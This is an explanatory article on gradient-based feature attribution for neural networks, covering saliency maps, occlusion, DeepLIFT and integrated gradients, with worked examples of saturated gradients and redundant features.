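# Where gradient-based feature attribution fails: saturated gradients and features scored one at a time

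## Scoring features by their gradients, and the two assumptions behind it

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature a number, called an attribution score, that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to the output. A feature is one input to the model, such as a pixel of an image, a letter of a DNA sequence or a word in a film review. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature at the actual input.

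Gradient-based methods are fast and work on almost any neural network, but they mislead in two well-known ways. First, the gradient can be close to zero for a feature that mattered a lot. Second, these methods score each feature by varying it while all the others stay fixed, so the score can be far too low or too high when features overlap or work jointly.

People want attributions because a neural network gives an answer without reasons, and the answer can be right for bad reasons. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the test photographs had the same snow, accuracy would not reveal this shortcut, but a map of attribution scores might. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) mentions the same use for systems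 that detect COVID-19, along with debugging, studying how a molecule's structure relates to its activity, and work on large language models.

For a model with 100 features, an attribution method has to turn one output into 100 scores. Infinitely many lists of scores would add up correctly, so every method needs assumptions to choose among them. The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is that no attribution method is assumption-free, and that a heatmap means little until its user knows which assumptions went into it.

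### How one backward pass gives every slope

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Many image networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones.

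Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, finds the slopes for all features together by working from the output back to the input. Measuring each slope separately, by changing one feature slightly and running the network again, would take an extra run for each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output F = 4h. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is 2, so h = 2 and F = 8. We find each feature's slope by working backwards from the output. F rises by 4 for each unit of h, and because the ReLU is active, h rises by 1 for each unit of the sum. The sum rises by 2 for each unit of x₁ and by 1 for each unit of x₂. Multiplying these rates gives slopes of 8 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. Both features share the first two rates, so we compute those only once. In a deep network, this reuse means that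 one forward and one backward pass are enough, however many features there are. If several routes lead from a feature to the output, we multiply the rates along each route and add the products to get the slope.

At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the sum is −1, so the ReLU is inactive and its slope is 0. The chain rule multiplies by this slope when computing each feature's gradient, so both gradients are 0.

### Saliency maps

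Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) made an early proposal to explain single predictions this way in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They explain a prediction by the gradient of the predicted class probability at that data point. They tried this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten known to be toxic came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to detoxify had a mean rank of 138.

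The same data show why a single ranking for the whole model is not enough. Epoxides, one of the toxic substructures, had positive slopes in almost all the compounds that contained them, but slopes just below zero in steroids. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that epoxides do not make steroids toxic.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a large image classifier's class score with respect to the pixels and called the resulting picture a saliency map. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels.

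They then used the maps and a colour-segmentation step to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on labelled object locations. Their own system was trained only on image labels, so the gradient evidently carries information about where the object is.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues read the slope as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. By the definition of a slope, this is a correct description of the score's sensitivity to each pixel. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) argue in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* that sensitivity need not explain the output, and report experiments in which gradients failed to pick out the important features.

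*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments that grow over ten years into a capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital would be $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. The second investment ranks higher by slope and the first by contribution to the final capital, and both rankings are correct.

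So the gradient is the right tool for a chemist who wants to know which small modification would make a compound safer, or for an attacker looking for the smallest change that fools a classifier. Explaining what produced an output instead requires comparing the input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Sarpong and Commey list common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, an example from the training set, or a blurred copy of the image. Even with a baseline, the scores describe the model, so a high score for a substructure does not show that it causes mutations in a living cell.

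The simplest way to bring in the baseline is gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's value, or by its difference from the baseline if the baseline is not zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. It is calculated as if the slope at the actual input stayed the same all the way to the baseline.

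Occlusion changes part of the input and measures the effect on the output, rather than estimating that effect from a gradient. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball", an object elsewhere in the picture. When occlusion is applied to single features, a feature's score is the output at the original input minus the output with that feature set to its baseline value. This requires a separate run of the network for every feature or patch, and Ancona and colleagues report that some perturbation methods can take hours for a single image.

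Many methods are designed to satisfy completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, or Σᵢ Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x′), where Rᵢ is the score of feature i, x the input and x′ the baseline. Completeness is also called summation-to-delta or conservation, and in game theory, efficiency. A complete set of scores accounts for the whole change in the output exactly once, but it can still assign parts of that change to the wrong features.

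### A linear model, where everything agrees

The function F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 outputs 5 at the input (2, 1) and 1 at the baseline (0, 0), a difference of 4 to divide between the two features. The slopes are 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. Occlusion scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature is set to zero. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 5 to −1, a score of 6, and setting x₂ to zero raises it from 5 to 7, a score of −2.

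| Feature | Value | Slope | Gradient × input | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| x₂ | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | | | 4 | 4 |

Both methods are complete and give the same scores. Neither method assigns the constant 1 to a feature, because the output already includes it at the baseline.

This works because the model has two properties. First, each feature's slope is constant from the baseline to the input. For x₁, it is 3 at (0, 0), at (2, 1) and everywhere between. Second, the effect of one feature does not depend on the value of the other. Moving x₁ from 0 to 2 adds 6 whether x₂ is 0 or 1.

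Gradient × input relies on both properties, but occlusion needs only the second. Ancona and colleagues show that a feature's occlusion score equals its value multiplied by the average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its value, so the slope doesn't have to be constant. For example, for F = x₁² + x₂ at (2, 1), occlusion gives scores of 4 and 1, which add up to the output of 5. Gradient × input gives x₁ a score of 8, because it multiplies the slope at the input, 4, by the value of x₁, 2.

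### Saturation

In that example, the slope at the input is steeper than the average, so the score is too large. Saturation violates the first property in the opposite direction and is more troublesome. The output has stopped responding to the feature near the actual input, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though the feature affected the output earlier on the path from the baseline.

Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed that their explanation is a list of zeros at the centre of a cluster of data points, where the class probability peaks. They suggested looking at second derivatives, which can show which feature matters there but not whether more or less of it favours the class. They conceded that even second derivatives give no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat over a whole region.

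Saturation in a trained model is different from the vanishing gradients that slow training. Training uses the slope of the error with respect to the weights, and when that slope shrinks, the network stops improving. Attribution holds the weights fixed and uses the slope of the output with respect to the input. A network that trained well can still be saturated, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found for an accurate image classifier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They hypothesize that the slopes of important features flatten only after the network has learned those features adequately, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes. If they are right, gradients are least informative for inputs far from that boundary, where the network's predictions are most secure.

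### Importance isolation

Importance isolation is the assumption that one can score a feature by changing it while holding all the others fixed. It fails when the second property does not hold. This problem has no settled name. Some authors call it interaction and others redundancy, while philosophers of causation use "overdetermination" when each of two causes would have been enough on its own.

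Removing features one at a time can understate or overstate their importance. Sundararajan and colleagues note that removing a feature may change the output a little or a lot, depending on whether the feature combines "disjunctively or conjunctively" with the rest. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. If the output needs both, removing either one eliminates it, so each gets full credit. The occlusion maps in Ancona and colleagues' paper show a related effect on a real photograph. The map changes with the size of the grey patch, and only the larger patches pick out the main subject.

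No formula can remove the difficulty altogether, because one number per feature is too few to describe how features act in combination. Ancona and colleagues tested whether the scores of any group of features add up to the change in the model's output when that group is removed. They compared five methods, including gradient × input and occlusion, and proved that all five pass this test for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they give identical scores. This happened in practice with a shallow network that judged film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context and the choice of method made no difference.

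### Changing the backward pass

Several methods keep the backward pass but change its rules. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks negative values at every ReLU on the way back. It produces sharp pictures, but the result is not a true gradient, and Deng and colleagues cite a proof that the method recovers the input image and does not reflect the network's decision.

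*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer in proportion to their contributions and keeping the total constant. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in ReLU networks its basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input when the biases also receive a share, so a feature with zero slope still scores zero. Two later methods address the zero slope directly. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, and integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the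 input.

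## A two-input network whose output stops rising

Shrikumar and colleagues introduce the saturation problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, i₁ and i₂, one hidden ReLU unit h and one output y:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

At the baseline (0, 0), h is 1 and y is 0. As the inputs grow, h shrinks and y rises by the same amount, until i₁ + i₂ reaches 1. Beyond that point h stays at 0 and y stays at 1. If each input is either 0 or 1, the network computes "i₁ or i₂":

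| i₁ | i₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is y = 1 at (1, 1). The output rose by 1 from the baseline and only the two inputs changed, so a complete set of scores has to add up to 1. The network treats the inputs identically, so the obvious score for each is 0.5.

### Four methods that score both inputs zero

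At (1, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is inactive and its slope is 0. The slope of y with respect to h is −1, but the chain rule multiplies it by 0. The gradient of y with respect to each input is therefore 0, and so is gradient × input.

Guided backpropagation gives zero for two separate reasons. The ReLU is inactive, and the value passed back to it is −1, which the method blocks because it is negative. The second reason applies even without saturation. At (0.3, 0.3), y is 0.6 and both slopes are 1, so gradient × input correctly gives 0.3 to each input, while guided backpropagation still gives 0.

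Occlusion sets i₁ to 0, runs the network at (0, 1) and gets y = 1, the same output as before. The score of i₁ is therefore 0, and the score of i₂ is also 0 by symmetry.

Occlusion fails in the two-input network even though it uses no gradient and moves a feature all the way to its baseline value. It works with a single input: for y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁) at i₁ = 2, the slope is 0, but removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives the correct score of 1. In the two-input network, the other input stays at 1 and keeps y at its maximum. The output is flat along the whole path from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so the average slope along it is also 0.

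### Removing inputs and adding them

One could also start from the baseline and switch on one input at a time. *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 framework for such methods, gives formulas for both comparisons and describes adding features to the empty set as "essentially the reverse" of removing them from the full set. Here they give opposite errors:

| Comparison | Effect of i₁ | Effect of i₂ | Sum |
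|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input from (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one input to (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual change from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | | | 1 |

Either input alone can raise y by the full amount, so removing one while the other is on leaves y unchanged, and neither gets any credit. Adding one while the other is off gives it full credit. A larger step therefore avoids the flat slope but doesn't fix the problem of scoring inputs one at a time. Averaging the two rows gives 0.5 for each input. For two features, this average is the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect over all orders of switching the features on.

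The same redundancy occurs in real DNA. In *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict how strongly a stretch of 145 DNA letters activates a gene. A common way to explain such a network is to change each letter to each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and record how the prediction changes, which takes 435 runs per sequence. But a sequence can contain two neighbouring motifs (short patterns that proteins bind to) when only one is needed. An accurate network would then predict the same activity after a mutation in either motif alone, so this method would miss both even though the network is right. Movva and colleagues chose DeepLIFT partly for this reason, and found that letters with strong scores overlapped known binding sites more often than control letters did.

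### How DeepLIFT computes its scores

DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline, which it calls the reference, and records every unit's activation. It then runs the network on the actual input and subtracts the reference activations to get each unit's difference from reference, written Δ. A backward pass divides the output's difference among the inputs.

Completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta, has to hold at every stage. If C(xᵢ, t) is the contribution of unit xᵢ to a later unit t, then

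Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt.

To pass contributions back through several layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it, m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx. It resembles a slope, but over the whole distance from the baseline instead of an infinitesimal step. Multipliers also follow a chain rule. For inputs xᵢ, hidden units yⱼ and output z,

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z).

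Under this rule, the inputs' contributions to the output still add up to Δz. If we multiply both sides by Δxᵢ and sum over the inputs, the contributions to each hidden unit add up to Δyⱼ. Multiplying each Δyⱼ by m(yⱼ, z) and summing over the hidden units then gives Δz.

Two rules supply the multipliers for single steps. The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, so each multiplier is the weight. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and receives no score. The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as the ReLU. That input accounts for the entire change in y, so its multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope, which the ratio approaches.

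In the two-input network, let s = 1 − i₁ − i₂ be the sum inside the ReLU:

| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ and i₂, each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Linear rule gives a multiplier of −1 from each input to s and from h to y. The Rescale rule gives a multiplier of (−1)/(−2) = 0.5 from s to h. The multiplier from each input to y is the product of these, (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input changed by 1, so each scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the change in y.

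The gradient calculation has the same three factors, except that the middle one is 0. Ancona and colleagues proved that, in general, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinear function replaced by its average slope between baseline and input. Here, as s falls from 1 to −1, the ReLU has slope 1 for the first half and slope 0 for the second, so its average slope is 0.5. Programmers can therefore implement the method by overriding a few slopes in standard software, and it still needs only one backward pass.

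In an example from the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, both inputs fall from 0 to −1, a hidden ReLU drops from 2 to 0, and the output drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The ReLU's drop lowered the output, but the gradients are zero because the ReLU is now inactive. DeepLIFT assigns one third of the −0.4 change in output to x₁ and two thirds to x₂.

### What the scores depend on

The score of 0.5 for i₁ is its share of the total change in output. Removing i₁ alone would leave the output unchanged. Summation-to-delta requires only that the scores add up to the total change, which is 1 here, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would also satisfy it. At the input (2, 1), DeepLIFT gives 2/3 to i₁ and 1/3 to i₂, in proportion to how far each moved the sum inside the ReLU. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because either input alone would produce the full change. Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation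 of Shapley values, and in this network the approximation is exact at (1, 1) but not at (2, 1).

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), where y is already 1, the output does not change at (1, 1) and both scores are 0. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, one option is a shuffled copy of the sequence. *ChromBPNet*, a model of how accessible DNA is to proteins, comes with scores averaged over 20 shuffled copies, which keep the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs but scramble the motifs. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* also uses 20 shuffled copies, and *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* also relies on DeepLIFT to score individual DNA letters.

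The two rules do not cover units that multiply their inputs, such as the gates in some recurrent networks. Ancona and colleagues show this with the function max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂). At (2, 1), both factors are 1, so the output has risen from 0 to 1. If the backward pass uses the ordinary slopes of the product, x₁ and x₂ each score 1, for a total of 2. The total is too high because each slope holds the other factor fixed, so the factors are again scored one at a time. The 2016 version had a separate rule for products, which uses the other factor's baseline value plus half its difference. That rule gives each input 0.5 here, for the correct total of 1.

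Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores closely matched those of integrated gradients on most models they tested, but not on a recurrent network with multiplicative gates. A separate objection is that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

### A small excess over a threshold

Gradient × input can also give scores that are far too high. Consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, y = max(0, x − 10), and a baseline of 0. Just above x = 10, the slope jumps from 0 to 1, and gradient × input multiplies that slope by the whole of x:

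| x | y | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

At x = 10.01, the output has risen by only 0.01, but gradient × input gives x a score of 10.01. The scores add up to the change in output only if the bias receives −10, which is of little use to someone asking about the features. DeepLIFT's multiplier is 0.01/10.01, so its score for x is 0.01 and grows smoothly as x rises. Occlusion also gives 0.01, because there is no second input to affect the result.

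Shrikumar and colleagues observed this failure in a network trained on simulated DNA, where they could measure how closely each stretch of letters matched a motif. Scores from gradient × input rose suddenly at a certain match strength, then barely increased for stronger matches. As a result, some weak matches that arose by chance received high scores. DeepLIFT's scores increased more gradually.

Saturation and thresholding cause trouble more often in some models than in others. On a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, the same researchers used attribution scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Integrated gradients corrects both failures, but it did only about as well as gradient × input. The researchers took this as a sign that neither failure was common in that network. DeepLIFT did best, but only with its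 RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Its results were worse with the Rescale rule, so this test is not evidence that correcting saturation helped.

### Logit or probability

Many classifiers end with a function that is itself prone to saturation. The sigmoid turns a number of any size, called the logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues compare two inputs:

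| Input | Probability | Scores on the probability | Scores on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | almost 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| (100, 100) | almost 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

The value of x₁ doubles from the first input to the second, but its score on the probability halves. The probability can rise by at most 0.5 from this baseline, and under summation-to-delta the feature scores must add up to that rise. Each piece of evidence for a class therefore gets a smaller score as more evidence is added. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues compute scores for the logit, which has no upper limit.

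With more than two classes, the softmax function converts one logit per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raises all the logits equally has no effect on the prediction but still gets a high score on each logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit can give the logits' gradients any pattern without changing any prediction.

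Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified a standard image classifier by adding ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer. The heatmaps for the logits now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while the heatmaps for the probabilities stayed the same.

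Lerma and Lucas suggest that the weakness extends to DeepLIFT. But Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a correction that subtracts a feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class. This would cancel the alteration, because the added amount contributes equally to every logit.

Researchers still disagree about whether to explain a network's probabilities or its logits. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, especially for methods such as integrated gradients that add up slopes along a path, but they think methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. In the experiments in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), by contrast, path methods did better with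 logits and methods of the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities.

A theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) helps to explain what each choice offers. If E_c is Grad-CAM's heatmap for the logit of class c, and p_c is that class's probability, then the heatmap for the probability is

p_c · Σₖ pₖ (E_c − Eₖ),

where k runs over the other classes. Anything common to all the logits cancels in the differences, so the heatmap shows what favours class c over its rivals. But as p_c approaches 1, every other pₖ approaches 0 and the whole heatmap fades.

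Attributing the difference between two classes' logits to the input features avoids both problems. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the difference unchanged, and the difference does not level off as the classifier becomes more certain. The user has to choose which class to compare against. The user also still needs a method that can handle units that saturate earlier in the network, as h does at (1, 1).

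## A photograph of a camera in an image classifier

The two-input network saturates by design, but Sundararajan and colleagues found the same problem in Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They gave it a photograph of a camera, which it labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. They then scored each pixel by the gradient of that probability, adding up the absolute values over the three colour channels. Most of the high-scoring pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it, although one would expect the highest scores on the camera itself or on helpful context such as the lens cap.

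Either the network relied on the background, or the gradient was a poor guide to what it relied on. To find out which, the researchers blacked out parts of the image to the left of and above the camera. The label stayed the same and its probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. Most of the large gradients in the altered image still lay outside the camera. The researchers concluded that the gradient was misleading.

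The check is a form of occlusion, which gave zero to both inputs of the two-input network even though they mattered. The background could in principle have been redundant evidence, with the camera alone enough to keep the probability near 1. So the check shows that the background pixels were unnecessary for the prediction, which is slightly weaker than showing that the network didn't use them.

### How common saturation is

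To see how often Inception saturates, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random ImageNet photographs and multiplied the pixel values in each by a factor α, from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). They plotted the probability of the winning class as α rose. All thirty curves levelled off, most by α = 0.2.

The softmax, which keeps probabilities from exceeding 1, was not the only cause of this flattening. The curves also flattened for images whose final probability was well below 1. The curves for the logits flattened too, so explaining the logit instead of the probability would not have removed the saturation. Layers inside the network showed the same saturation. The researchers compared each layer's activations on the dimmed image with those on the original. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance between the two was below 0.01 for every α above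 0.6 (a distance of 0 means the activations are proportional).

The curve can be flat at full brightness even if individual pixels have large gradients, because its slope there is the sum of gradient × input over all pixels, and large positive and negative terms could cancel. For the camera photograph, the average gradient size, measured directly, was large at low brightness and almost zero near full brightness. At low brightness the largest gradients were on the camera, and the area above it gained importance only as α rose.

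Two other networks also saturated, but to different degrees. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the output was flat only for α between 0.9 and 1. In a language model that the researchers tested on 20 passages, all but one of the curves were flat near α = 1.

These networks made good predictions, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that gradients flatten only after a network has learned the features. One could test this hypothesis by computing gradients at successive stages of training.

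### Integrated gradients

If the informative gradients occur at low brightness, an attribution score should include them. Integrated gradients (IG) does this by using the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The points on the line are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. For Inception, the baseline was a black image, so these points are the dimmed photographs. The choice of baseline also affects the attributions.

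As α increases, each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′). The total has one term for each feature, and the term for feature i is its integrated gradient:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

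The scores are complete because they are the terms that add up to that total. Gradient × input uses the slope at the input, while IG uses the average slope along the whole line.

A computer approximates the integral with a Riemann sum, which averages the slopes at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to compare the sum of the scores with the change in output, and to use more points if the two differ.

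Their simplest example of saturation is the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, where gradient × input gives 0. Along the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. The Riemann sum approaches this value from below:

| Points m | Approximate score of x |
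|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.993 |

In the two-input network at (1, 1), both inputs grow together from the baseline (0, 0), and y stops rising halfway, when each has reached 0.5. The slope of y with respect to each input is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each input scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, as with DeepLIFT. At (2, 1), y stops rising a third of the way along, so the scores are 2/3 and 1/3, which also match DeepLIFT's.

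The flat part of the line adds nothing in these examples, although in a large network noisy slopes there can add up. Corners in ReLU networks can also undermine the guarantee of completeness. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the conditions stated in 2017, that the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, do not guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up the slopes gives 0. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has a fixed limit, provided that the function has a gradient at almost every point on the line. Common networks meet the first condition but can break the second. For max(x₁, x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the crease where x₁ = x₂, and the gradient does not exist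 there.

It is less obvious why slopes measured on dim images should explain a prediction about a bright one. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that scaling up from the baseline activates the network's units one after another, so the line from the baseline to the image passes through most of the activations that lead to the prediction. Inception's training data presumably included some dark photographs. But scaling a molecule's features to 40% of their values does not produce a molecule, so for molecules the argument has to rest on the network treating its inputs as continuous numbers.

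### Tests against the plain gradient

Sundararajan and colleagues compared IG with the plain gradient in two tests on Inception. In the first, they took 150 random images, ranked the pixels by each method and blacked out the top 5,000, about 10% of each image, in 50 steps of 100 pixels. At each step they recorded the average drop in the winning class's score up to that point. The drop was larger when IG had chosen the pixels.

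The researchers had doubts about this result. A photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. The comparison also changes two things at once, since IG averages the slope along the line and multiplies it by the pixel's brightness, while the plain gradient does neither. Blacking out a pixel that is already black has no effect, so multiplying by brightness should improve the ranking in this test even without the averaging. A comparison with gradient × input would have separated the two effects.

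The second test used 100 random images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. The boxes had to cover less than two thirds of the image, and blacking them out had to lower the score significantly. On 82 of the 100 images, IG placed a larger share of its attribution inside the boxes than the plain gradient did, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. The test assumes that attribution belongs inside the boxes, which is doubtful. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted the leaf, which may have helped the network recognise the butterfly. A method that correctly attributes part of the score to such context would do worse on this test.

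Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that they had found no perfect test. They spent much of their time looking at heatmaps, a process they called subjective and open to cherry-picking.

They also applied IG to the language model, a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a news text. After "the shareholders claimed more", it gave "than" a probability of 0.5307:

| Word | Integrated gradient | Gradient |
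|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |
| Sum | 0.5322 | |

"Than" often follows "more" in English, so the high score for "more" is plausible, but its gradient is tiny and has the wrong sign. In a second sentence, the model had to predict the company name "ual", which had appeared a few words earlier. IG gave that earlier "ual" the highest score, while "after" had the highest gradient score. The researchers picked both examples, and we can judge the scores only by what we expect a language model to use.

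One finding did not depend on such expectations. When the researchers applied IG to a different version of the molecule network, several carbon atoms in one molecule received exactly the same score, 0.0043, although they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's design. Its single convolution layer was not enough to mix information about atoms with information about their bonds, so the network treated those atoms identically. This shows that attribution can reveal a flaw in a network with good accuracy. It does not show that IG is better than simpler methods, because atoms that the network treats identically also have identical gradients.

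### Handwritten digits, where averaging made no difference

Shrikumar and colleagues made the missing comparison in a digit-erasing experiment they ran to test DeepLIFT, and IG did about as well as gradient × input. To choose which pixels to erase, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or a fifth of the image. They then measured how far the network's log-odds had shifted from the original digit towards the target on 1,000 test images.

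Using 10 points on the line instead of 5 made little difference, so a coarse approximation probably did not hold IG back. The best version of DeepLIFT beat both, so the test could detect differences between some methods. That leaves the researchers' explanation, that saturation was rare here. Their network had only two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the softmax, far fewer than Inception, but the experiment does not show whether depth explains the difference.

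Averaging helps only if the slopes change between the baseline and the input. Checking this for a given network with the dimming experiment takes little compute, because plotting the output along the line requires only forward passes.

### Axioms instead of tests

By 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had largely given up on settling the matter by experiment. None of the tests they could think of could separate a bad attribution method from a bad model, or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural images. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have. Besides completeness, they proposed five:

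| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a nonzero score |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function have the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the scores for each model |
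| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, their scores are equal |

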